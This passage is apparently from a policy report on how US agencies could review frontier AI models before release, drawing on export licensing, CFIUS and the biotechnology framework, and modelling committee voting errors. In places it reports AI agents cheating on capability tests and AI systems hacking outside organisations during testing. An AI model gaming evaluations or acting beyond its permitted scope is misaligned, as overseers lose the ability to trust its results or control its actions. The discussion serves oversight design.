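A department that loses at one step has five days to appeal to the next. With the nine days for the first check and the 30 for recommendations, the limits add up to 9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90 days, which is Commerce's deadline to resolve an application or refer it to the president. The count excludes pauses, such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question. It also ends when the case reaches the president. The order sets no deadline for the president's decision, whereas in CFIUS cases the president has 15 days.

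Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, described its work in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. The chair is a Commerce employee but is supposed to act like a neutral judge, applying existing rules to the facts. Kim thinks a department that dislikes the rules should get them changed rather than seek an exception in one case. Intelligence officials may attend but have no vote. If the four assistant secretaries tie, the chair's original decision stands.

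The 2018 law, in the text published by GovInfo, makes an exception to the chair's power by allowing the Operating Committee to decide by majority vote on jet-engine "hot section" technology, commercial communication satellites, and emerging or foundational technology. If Commerce classified frontier models as emerging or foundational technology, Defense, Energy and State could outvote it at the first step.

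Appeals are rare. Kim said that about 1 per cent of applications have traditionally reached the Operating Committee, with 5 to 10 per cent of its decisions going on to the assistant secretaries and very few to the cabinet-level board. At the 2025 volume of about 30,500 applications, those rates would mean roughly 300 disputes a year at the first step and 15 to 30 at the second. One reason is that each appeal requires a more senior signature. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first, and the head of the department must sign the next. Kim ran this process and was defending it against a proposal in Congress to change it, so the praise should be discounted somewhat, but nobody outside government knows the numbers better.

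If the decision is to deny the licence, the bureau must tell the applicant within five days, giving the legal basis and, as far as secrecy permits, the particular reasons. It must also say which changes, if any, might lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 offered nothing comparable, because it imposed a licence requirement rather than ruling on an application.

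### Longer waits and a new policy on chips

Long waits were the main trouble with this system for most exporters in 2025 and 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 60 in 2024, and stresses that this was well under the 90-day benchmark despite a 43-day government shutdown. Critics compare it with fiscal 2023, when the bureau took an average of 38 days to process 37,943 applications and denied 2 per cent of them, as Marine Link reported. Both comparisons are accurate. The slowdown had mostly happened by the end of 2024, before the current administration took office, but the bureau did not reverse it in 2025, even though it handled about a fifth fewer applications than in 2023.

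Exporters of advanced technology report much longer reviews. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 of them in early 2026. Its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found that 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the legal limit. Several said that applications for China seemed to sit at the last stage until the bureau's leaders settled on a policy. CSIS acknowledges that the sample is small, that about two-thirds of it comes from the semiconductor industry, and that firms with a grievance were more likely to answer. Both sets of figures can still be right, because an average over all processed cases includes many routine ones and excludes applications that are still pending.

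Staffing is probably part of the cause. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the bureau's resources in 2025 and recommended a long-term workforce plan, which the bureau had not attempted since 2016, and better communication with the other departments about licences (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*, 2025). According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff. In a survey for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30 per cent of companies thought that the bureau followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 per cent for the other export control agencies.

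Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China show how much the outcome depends on policy that officials set outside the review process. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Trump had already approved the sales in principle, but applications still had to go to State, Defense and Energy. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* cites a Financial Times report that State was still reviewing them after Commerce had finished its analysis.

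Reviewing departments could evidently slow chip sales that the president wanted, but Commerce still approved them. It cleared the sale of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee's figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, reported that Commerce had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. A cabinet department can escalate an objection to the president, but that helps little when the president has already taken a side.

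The starting presumption may matter as much as the votes. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why a sale should go ahead, whereas under case-by-case review, a department that objects has to win the argument about each customer. Whichever review process they copied, designers of a model review would also have to choose whether the default is to release a model or hold it.

Two other changes affect the system's use as a template. A 2025 law requires Commerce to send Congress a non-public annual report on licence applications for recipients that are both on Commerce's restricted lists and in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025). In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the formal rescission of the Biden-era rule on model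 weights, which Commerce had never enforced.

### From deals and shipments to models

Reviewers in both processes know who will get the company or the chips before they decide. CFIUS judges a specific buyer and deal. Export officials judge an item, a destination and a user, and a licence covers only the parties and uses named in the application. A developer that puts a model on general sale cannot list its users and their uses in advance, because anyone can open an account.

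This undermines the first part of the CFIUS risk analysis. Intelligence officers can investigate whether one fund answers to a hostile government. With a model on general sale, some user will certainly have bad intentions, so reviewers would learn nothing by asking about intentions. They would have to focus on what new abilities the model gives an attacker and how well hospitals, banks and power grids would withstand an attack. CAISSI's testers can measure the first, and CISA knows a good deal about the second. The intelligence agencies would have the narrower job of identifying states and criminal groups that want to attack but lack the skill the model would supply.

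Early release to trusted partners fits the export and foreign-investment review models much better. Lutnick's list of organisations approved for Mythos 5 worked rather like an export licence with named users. Commerce could refer such a list to Defense, Energy and State, require them to give reasons for any objection, and send disputes to more senior officials. CFIUS-style threat assessments would also make sense, since each partner is a known organisation with owners and a track record.

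General access over the internet is a harder case, though Commerce has begun to regulate something similar. The November rule restricts exports of chips to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power remotely to companies based in Macau or in embargoed countries. Data centres have to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Commerce could ask AI developers to do the same for their biggest customers. That would help against a foreign company that needs heavy use of a model for months, but less against hackers, who may need only an ordinary account and a false name.

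Approval conditions would also work well for AI models, as long as the developer keeps the model on computers it controls. The government could then continue to deal with the developer after approval, as it does with the parties to a CFIUS agreement, and ask for logs, inspections and outside audits. CFIUS has also been testing a "Known Investor" programme, in which frequent buyers supply detailed information before they have a deal to file. This would suit AI even better than investment, because the same few developers would return with every new model, and much of what reviewers need to know about their security would stay the same.

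A safe harbour would need more adaptation. CFIUS clears a deal with fixed terms, and a material change calls for a new notice, but developers constantly revise models and their safeguards after release. A clearance would have to name a version and specify which changes require another review. Otherwise, the protection would either cover a model that nobody had tested or lapse with the first minor update.

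The export escalation process would also handle a different mix of cases if it were used for frontier models. Only about 1 per cent of export applications reach the Operating Committee, because most of the others resemble cases that the departments have already settled. Kim listed novel issues among the usual reasons for escalation, and recalled that disputes multiplied after 2019, when new restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese companies left it unclear what officials should approve. Nearly every new frontier model is likely to raise novel issues. Senior officials could cope with the number, perhaps a few dozen models a year against 30,500 export applications, but they would often have to rule on disputed technical evidence within 11 days, with few precedents.

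Both templates fail for published weights. A president can order a foreign buyer to sell a company years after the purchase, and Commerce can stop the next shipment by revoking an export licence without notice. Neither power works on weights that people have already copied, so wrongly clearing an open model does more harm than wrongly clearing an equally capable closed one. This makes *C* in the earlier inequality larger for an open model, so an agency should hold it at a lower probability of danger. The August framework does the opposite, reportedly exempting open models.

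## Which models are reviewed, and which agency tests for what

Before reviewing AI models, officials need a rule for choosing the few worth examining, and they need to divide the testing among agencies that each understand only some of the dangers. Officials who review foreign purchases or exports have less to decide in advance, because the buyer or exporter files about a specific deal or shipment.

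### Compute, capability or an official's judgement

An entry rule can rest on the computing power that went into training, on test results, or on an official's judgement.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI selected models by computing power, requiring developers to report on those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Trump rescinded the order in 2025, but a draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same threshold, and European Union law uses 10^25, as De Mooy notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). EU law presumes that a model that reaches its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold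 as posing systemic risk.

A developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross either threshold. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. A planned model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is far above the European threshold and just below the American one.

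This developer would cross 10^26 at about 33 trillion tokens, so it could stay under the threshold by stopping at 32 trillion. Better training methods also make the threshold less effective, even if nobody tries to evade it. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, after two years a developer could match a 10^26 model with about a ninth of the compute.

Later training is a bigger problem. Suppose the developer trains its finished model on another 100 billion tokens of hacking exercises. That adds 3 × 10^23 operations, a third of 1 per cent of the original run, and might take the model from mediocre to good at hacking. Under a compute rule, the change would hardly count. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third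 of the original compute. The hacking training would have to be about 100 times longer to reach that threshold.

A threshold based on tested capability is closer to what worries officials. Executive Order 14409 uses one, but the threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. De Mooy thinks developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will face review. She points out that export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computing hardware, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The comparison is imperfect because a developer has to discover how well its model can hack and can't choose it the way an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key. Still, officials could publish the kinds of ability that count, such as breaking into a defended network unaided, without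 publishing the test.

The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the testers try. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's best performance, and a developer that wanted a low score could supply a poor setup. AI agents can also score too high by cheating, a problem on which CAISI has published research.

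A fixed capability threshold goes out of date as well. Once ordinary models can pass it, the NSA's director has to either review dozens of them or raise the threshold and exempt models that would have alarmed officials in 2026. The order's text in the Federal Register also doesn't address retraining. A model that fell below the threshold in August might be above it in November after further training, but the order doesn't require the developer to ask again.

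Letting officials decide which models to review is the hardest entry rule to predict and probably the hardest to evade by technical means. When officials judged GPT-5.6 to be "Mythos-like", OpenAI held back all three models in the series, including the small one, and a smaller training run would not have avoided this. Officials can also extend review to a new danger on the day it appears, but only if they notice it. They meet the largest developers regularly, while a strong biology model from a little-known company could reach the public before anyone in Washington had heard of it. Developers also have to guess whether officials would want to review a model again after an update.

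These rules would work better in sequence. The government could require developers to notify it of any model above a public compute threshold, use a short set of tests to decide which of those models get a full review, and let an official call in a model that both steps had missed, giving reasons in writing. De Mooy's proposal is similar. She would treat any threshold as an administrative screen, combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for material changes after training, and consider how the developer releases the model. For updates, repeating the short tests on each new version would take the least work. A full review would follow only if the score had risen substantially, or if the developer had added powerful tools or weakened the safeguards.

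### Settling who controls a disputed case

Some models will interest several agencies, and others won't clearly belong to any. Export officials have a procedure for a similar problem. The State Department controls weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department controls most other sensitive goods. A company that makes thermal cameras, which both soldiers and firefighters use, needs to know which department's rules apply before it can export one.

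The company checks the Munitions List first. If it is unclear whether the list covers the camera, the company files a "commodity jurisdiction" request with State, describing the camera's design, performance and sales. State consults Defense and Commerce, then issues a written determination. The customer's intended use alone does not settle the question. If State has not decided within 45 days, the company can ask it to speed up the case. The company can also appeal the determination to more senior officials at State. While waiting, a cautious exporter treats the camera as a munition, because State's rules are generally stricter.

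The rulings can look strange. In 1994 the State Department ruled that a printed book containing encryption code was outside its control, but that a disk with the same code was a munition.

A similar procedure would help a developer that did not know whether its model, such as one for protein design, needed government review. The developer could send one request to CAISSI, which would consult the NSA and the Departments of Energy and Health and Human Services, then reply in writing. CAISSI would be more impartial than the State Department is in export cases, where State rules on its own claim to jurisdiction. CAISSI has no power of its own to block a release, so it would gain less from claiming the case.

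The procedure is meant to put each item under one department, but a frontier model can pose both hacking and biological risks. The procedure is therefore a good way to choose a lead agency, but it is poorly suited to choosing the testers.

### The 2024 split by hazard

In October 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* assigned testing for each hazard to the agencies that knew most about it. It made the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, the main point of contact for developers. All the testing was voluntary for developers.

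| Hazard | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Public basis since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | AI Safety Institute | NSA | CAISSI's mandate; Executive Order 14409 for the NSA |
| **Nuclear and radiological** | Energy | Energy | No new assignment; Energy keeps its statutory role in nuclear secrets |
| **Biological and chemical** | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan together | CAISSI's mandate, for unclassified tests only |
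| **Models acting autonomously** | AI Safety Institute | No agency named | Not named in CAISSI's mandate |

The memorandum also required every agency that tested a model to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the protection of secrets. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on any recommended fixes. Energy had to complete its first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of getting the model. It also had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make it more capable. The institute and Energy were each required to report to the president at least once a year.

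The division of work was least settled in biology and chemistry. Three agencies had 210 days to write a plan for classified tests, which had to include safeguards against the tests being mistaken for weapons development. The agencies' descriptions of their roles also overlapped. The institute led the unclassified tests in both fields, but the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described the department's role as leading on nuclear risk and coordinating assessments of "chemical, biological, and other threats" across the government.

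Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mainly covers AI used by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It does not restate the earlier division of testing by hazard, and it is not addressed to the Commerce Department. It gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for national security testing. A classified annex was due in September and may assign further responsibilities, but no public text does.

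Much of this division of work remains in place for other reasons. According to NIST, CAISI is still the industry's main contact and still leads unclassified tests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The June order gives the NSA its cyber role. The Department of Energy will likely keep testing models for nuclear risks, regardless of any memorandum, because it has the weapons experts.

The lost requirements mostly covered how agencies work together. No public rule now requires an agency to send its results to CAISI within 30 days, sets a deadline for Energy's nuclear tests, or requires the annual reports. Officials may still be doing all of this, but if they stopped, a developer or a member of Congress could not cite a public rule that requires it.

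### The task force and the developer agreements

Agencies cooperate day to day through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute chairs it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (November 2024). The first members came from Defense (including the NSA), Energy and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Through NIH, Health and Human Services can take part in model testing, even though Executive Order 14409 does not name the department. Treasury, which helped design the August framework, was not among the founding members.

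Task force members develop tests together and run joint exercises in which they try to make a model do harm. A presentation by NIST (2026) calls CAISI the "central hub" for model testing among the agencies and lists passing findings to national security officials as one of the task force's goals. The task force's published description does not give it a role in deciding whether models are released.

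The models come from agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. The presentation, from March, lists what such agreements with developers provide:

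- access to models before and after release;
- confidential sharing of results, so that the developer can improve its safeguards;
- a waiver of the developer's terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers to jailbreak the model.

The May agreements also support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A developer can therefore sign with one centre and still have specialists from several departments examine its model for different hazards.

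NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations shows that the centre had regular practice by May 2026. However, the agreements also cover assessments after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release or how many were full tests for weapons and hacking risks. The centre may therefore have examined fewer than 40 frontier models before the public got them.

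Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce forced it offline that summer, and that the centre's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Commerce therefore probably had some test results of its own when it acted, but the article reports that the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the outcome.

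### Testing staff and budgets

Reports put CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Counting half the loan brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The lower figure is the better guide to future budgets because the loan covered only the period up to September 2026.

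IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for about 28, with nothing left for computing or contractors. IFP estimates that a basic version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million. Before Mythos appeared, the president requested $27 million for 2027. The bill to put the centre into law provides $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects the centre to need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

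The president's science adviser told Congress that people with these skills can easily earn more in private companies. The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

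Dividing review by hazard also requires capable partner agencies, and some of them are shrinking. A January 2026 spending bill set CISA's budget at $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than before, although it included $20 million to fill critical posts, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Alger (2026) reported in *New Trump Administration Budget Cuts $707M from CISA Funding* that the president then proposed cutting another $707 million in 2027, as well as $40 million through a reorganisation of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. IFP found that CISA also still did not have access to Mythos weeks after its release, so the agency that helps defend power grids and hospitals could not test a model it was worried about.

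### Division by product: the case of biotechnology

Officials could instead divide models by product, sending medical models to one department and coding models to another. The United States has regulated biotechnology roughly this way since 1986, when the White House published a Coordinated Framework that relied on existing laws. The Agriculture Department looks mainly at risks to plants and livestock, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at pesticides and certain microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at food and drugs.

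Maize that makes its own insecticide falls under all three agencies. Developers have typically dealt with the Department of Agriculture about growing the plant, the EPA about the insecticide and the FDA about eating it, and have given each agency much of the same information about the inserted gene. The FDA's food consultation is voluntary, but developers routinely go through it. Separate approvals can also create a restriction that nobody can enforce. In 1998 the EPA approved a maize called StarLink for animal feed but not for human food, because it could not rule out allergies. Two years later StarLink turned up in taco shells, and food companies had to recall products across the country.

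The framework also left gaps. The Agriculture Department's authority over engineered plants rested largely on whether they might be plant pests, and many qualified because developers had made them with genetic material from a pest. Scotts, a lawn-care company, engineered a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass without using any such material. In 2011 the department concluded that its rules did not cover the grass, although a herbicide-resistant weed is a nuisance regardless of how it was made.

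Responsibility for some other products has moved between agencies. The FDA first reviewed Oxitec's mosquitoes, which were engineered to shrink the wild population, under its rules for animal drugs. In 2016 it finished an environmental review that favoured a trial in Florida. A year later it decided that mosquitoes meant to control a population were pesticides, which the EPA regulates. Oxitec then applied to the EPA with a newer mosquito, and the agency approved a trial in 2020.

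Frontier models would make these problems worse. A general-purpose model writes code, answers medical questions and explains chemistry, so it would fall under every department, and its developer would have to file with each one. A narrow model for designing viruses might fall under none if its maker sold it as research software. Dividing the tests by hazard avoids most of the repetition, provided that the developer submits the model once and the agencies all work from that submission. Some overlap would remain, as Energy's claim to coordinate on chemical and biological threats showed.

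### Putting the findings in one record

If several agencies test a model, someone has to combine the results. CAISSI could open a record when a developer submits a model and have each agency add its findings. Each entry would need to state the model version, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had, how long the testers spent on it and how confident they were. Without those details, a reader couldn't tell whether "no serious risk found" followed a month of attacks by experts or an afternoon of standard test questions. CAISSI is already working on common methods. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift (how much a model improves what a person could do without it) is open for comment until February 2027, according to NIST.

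A shared record would also help officials act on findings without blocking a model's release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed that CAISI pass a worrying cyber result to CISA, whose director could then use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals or local governments find and fix security weaknesses. The law allows this only when a specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a strong hacking model would probably qualify. That seems optimistic, since testers can show that a model makes attacks easier but can rarely predict a specific attack.

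Collecting each agency's results in one record would miss some dangers. Suppose a model can design a harmful piece of DNA and get an order for it past a DNA manufacturer's screening software. Biologists might find that the design is little use without the material, and cyber testers might rate evading one company's software as minor, so both results would look reassuring. Someone has to test the whole sequence, but when agencies divide the work by hazard, no one has that job unless the lead agency assigns it. De Mooy sees a similar gap in systems of several interacting models, where the danger can lie in the tools and permissions they share, so testing any one model would miss it.

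No agency is clearly responsible for testing for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot readily stop it. Biden had assigned the institute to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". CAISI's present mandate neither excludes nor assigns this work. The omission became awkward in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems each hacked outside organisations during testing, as Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. The White House completed its framework only weeks after the breaches, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

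A test of hacking ability measures what a model can do when asked, but the risk of losing control of a model also depends on what it does unprompted. The breaches happened during testing, so a review shortly before release could have come too late to prevent them. CAISSI has since issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. It is the most natural choice to test for this risk because it already studies how AI agents behave, but it would need a written assignment and the staff to carry it out.

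Secrecy limits how far agencies can combine their findings. An NSA tester may be unable to tell a colleague at CAISI how a model broke into a network, because the method would reveal what the NSA can do. Nuclear findings can require a separate clearance. The record could include a short unclassified result for each hazard, with the details in annexes for those cleared to read them. But if the result is only "above threshold", the developer learns little about what to fix, and other agencies can't check it for mistakes.

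Agencies that use the same tests can also make the same mistakes. If three agencies use different tests that each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, and the misses are independent, all three will miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of cases. If they all use the same test, they will all miss it in 20 per cent of cases, and the record will still show three favourable results. Real tests fall somewhere in between. According to the NIST presentation, security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, an error that every agency using such a benchmark would share. But common methods make results easier to compare, so agencies could reasonably share a core set of tests while each keeps some of its own.

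The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the cyber standard and judges models against it, with nobody positioned to catch errors. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. These outside testers could help catch errors, but they depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

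## Decision rules: who can block a release

Agencies may still disagree about a release when all their findings are in one record. The NSA might want to hold a model that Commerce would clear for release, so somebody needs the authority to decide between them.

### Four rules and the steps between them

A government can assign that authority in four ways:

- **One agency decides after consultation.** The others give their views, and the lead agency may reject them.
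- **A majority decides.** Each agency has one vote on whether to hold the model.
- **Any agency can block.** The model goes out only if all of them agree.
- **Any agency can object, but a higher body resolves the objection.** Export licensing works roughly like this, and so does CFIUS when its members can't agree.

American officials came close to two of these rules in June 2026. On June 12, Commerce acted alone against Anthropic's models, without interagency review. Less than two weeks later, Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6, which in effect gave each a veto.

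Several arrangements fall between free consultation and a veto, and Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, ranked them by how much they burden the deciding agency. At the light end, the EPA "may consult" other agencies about an application under pesticide law. For some pesticide rules, it must ask the Agriculture and Health departments for comments and publish any it receives within 30 days, along with its own response. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses a dam, it must adopt the recommendations of federal wildlife agencies unless it finds that they conflict with the law, and it must publish the findings behind any refusal. At the heavy end, the Interior Department can't issue rules on coal-mining waste until the EPA concurs.

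The wording of a statute can understate an agency's power. Under the Endangered Species Act, agencies only have to consult the wildlife services before a major project. But an agency that disregards their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so Freeman and Rossi call the consultation a veto in practice.

### How five agencies combine their errors

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares how organisations combine their members' mistakes. An organisation that requires every reviewer to approve a project accepts fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones, than an organisation that requires only one approval. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees that require a minimum number of approvals.

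Suppose five agencies examine every model independently, and each wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe models and misses 30 per cent of dangerous ones. If any agency can block a release, a safe model gets through only when all five clear it, which happens 77.4 per cent of the time (0.95^5). The agencies wrongly block the other 22.6 per cent of safe models. A dangerous model gets through only when all five miss it, which happens 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3^5).

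For the other voting rules, let *q* be the chance that one agency objects. The chance that exactly *j* of the five agencies object is *q*^*j* × (1 − *q*)^(5 − *j*), times the number of ways to choose *j* of the five. Adding up the relevant cases gives the following results.

| Rule | False holds (share of safe models) | False clearances (share of dangerous models) |
|---|---|---|
| **One agency decides, ignoring the rest** | 5% | 30% |
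| **Any one objection blocks** | 22.6% | 0.24% |
| **Two objections block** | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| **Three objections, a majority, block** | 0.12% | 16.3% |
| **Any objection goes to a higher body** | 1.1% | 30.2% |

A majority vote approves fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single agency would. Requiring two objections to block a release also reduces both errors, and is much better than a majority vote at stopping dangerous models. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz conclude that approval should require more than a bare majority when reviewers are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one and the expected harm from bad projects exceeds the expected benefit from good ones.

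The best rule also depends on how bad the government considers a false clearance relative to a false hold. If 5 per cent of models are dangerous, giving every agency a veto is best only when a false clearance is more than about 136 times as bad as a false hold. Requiring two objections is best when it is between about 3 and 136 times as bad, and requiring a majority is best below that. The two hypothetical agencies in the earlier example, which counted a false clearance as 99 and 4 times as bad, would disagree about holding a particular model but should both want the two-objection rule.

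The last row of the table is for a higher body that is as fallible as any one agency and judges the case afresh. Such a body ignores most of what the five agencies knew. A model is held only if an agency objects and the higher body upholds the objection, so a dangerous model can still be released after an agency has objected to it. Escalation works better if the higher body reads the agencies' evidence. If it dismissed 80 per cent of the wrongful objections and only 10 per cent of the correct ones, false holds would be 4.5 per cent and false clearances about 10 per cent. It would also be busy, since about a quarter of all models would draw at least one objection.

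Each extra agency also costs money. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if evaluation were free, an organisation could eliminate error by adding reviewers indefinitely. But evaluation is a significant expense for a centre as thinly funded as CAISSI.

These figures all concern a model that hasn't been released yet. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo a "veto player", and argues that change gets harder as veto players multiply and their views diverge. Vetoes therefore make it harder to release a model, but also harder to withdraw one that is already on sale. If all five agencies had to agree on a recall, they would withdraw a dangerous model only 0.7^5 = 17 per cent of the time. A law that gives agencies a veto over release therefore needs a separate rule for recalls.

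### When only one agency can see the danger

The calculations so far assume that the agencies are interchangeable, but several are involved because they know different things. Suppose a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, and only the Department of Energy has the knowledge to notice. Energy still catches it 70 per cent of the time. The other four can't recognise the danger, so they each object 5 per cent of the time, as they would to any safe model.

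Under majority rule, Energy's warning blocks the release only if at least two of those four agencies also object by chance, so the committee now clears the dangerous model 99 per cent of the time. The two-objection rule, which did well when the agencies were equally capable, clears it 87 per cent of the time. If one of the four decides alone and ignores Energy, it clears the model 95 per cent of the time.

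If every agency has a veto, the miss rate falls from 30 per cent, when only Energy has one, to 0.3 × 0.95^4 = 24.4 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from objections by agencies that can't detect the hazard. The government would get the same result by giving only Energy a veto and holding a random 18.5 per cent of the models it cleared. Either way, false holds would rise from 5 to 22.6 per cent.

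There is a strong argument for limiting each agency's veto to its own field and against settling specialist questions by a vote. The Department of Energy could block a model over nuclear risks and the NSA could block one over hacking. Each could comment on the other's subject but not block a release over it.

Field vetoes would prevent fewer false holds than they first appear to for a general-purpose model. If a model needed full tests in five fields, and each specialist wrongly objected 5 per cent of the time, the rate of false holds would return to 22.6 per cent. It would fall only if short tests first ruled out some fields. With two fields left, it would be 9.8 per cent. Someone would also have to decide which field a hazard belongs to, much as the State Department rules on exporters' commodity jurisdiction requests.

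No agency could veto a release over a hazard that isn't assigned to any agency, such as loss of control, or over a danger that combines several fields, such as the DNA order described earlier. The lead agency would need its own power to object in these cases.

### Shared evidence and shaded votes

Extra agencies add less protection when they share a test. In one scenario, all five agencies adopt the conclusion of one CAISSI report half the time and test independently the other half. If each agency has a veto, the rate of false holds is 13.8 per cent and the rate of false clearances is 15.1 per cent, which is about 60 times what it would be if the agencies always tested independently.

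Agencies may also read the same report and disagree about how much risk to accept, in which case the decision rule determines whose priorities prevail. Suppose five agencies all put a model's chance of being dangerous at 7 per cent, but their thresholds for objecting are 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent. If any agency can block a release, the strictest one decides, and it holds the model. Under majority rule the middle agency decides, and the model is released because 7 per cent is below that agency's 10 per cent threshold.

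Agencies can make better decisions if they share their evidence as well as their conclusions. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each reviewer passes on only a yes or a no, which hides weak warnings. Suppose each of five agencies finds something slightly worrying in its own field that doubles the odds of danger. If the chance of danger was initially put at 5 per cent, each agency on its own would raise it to 9.5 per cent. With thresholds of 10 per cent or more, all five would clear the model. If the findings are independent, combining them multiplies the odds by 32 and raises the chance of danger to 63 per cent.

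In a sensible procedure, each agency would therefore record its own assessment first, then share its evidence with the others, after which any agency could revise its assessment. Recording assessments first preserves some independence, and sharing evidence helps agencies notice warnings that are too weak to justify an objection alone.

Agencies may also object more or less readily than their evidence warrants. Giving each agency a veto can discourage objections. If 5 per cent of models are dangerous, an agency whose test flags a model would put the chance of danger at about 42 per cent. But its objection changes the outcome only when the other four agencies have cleared the model, and four independent clearances lower the chance to 0.7 per cent. An agency that trusted the others might reasonably keep quiet, even if it considered a false clearance 99 times worse than a false hold. If every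 agency reasoned this way, the vetoes would do little to stop dangerous releases.

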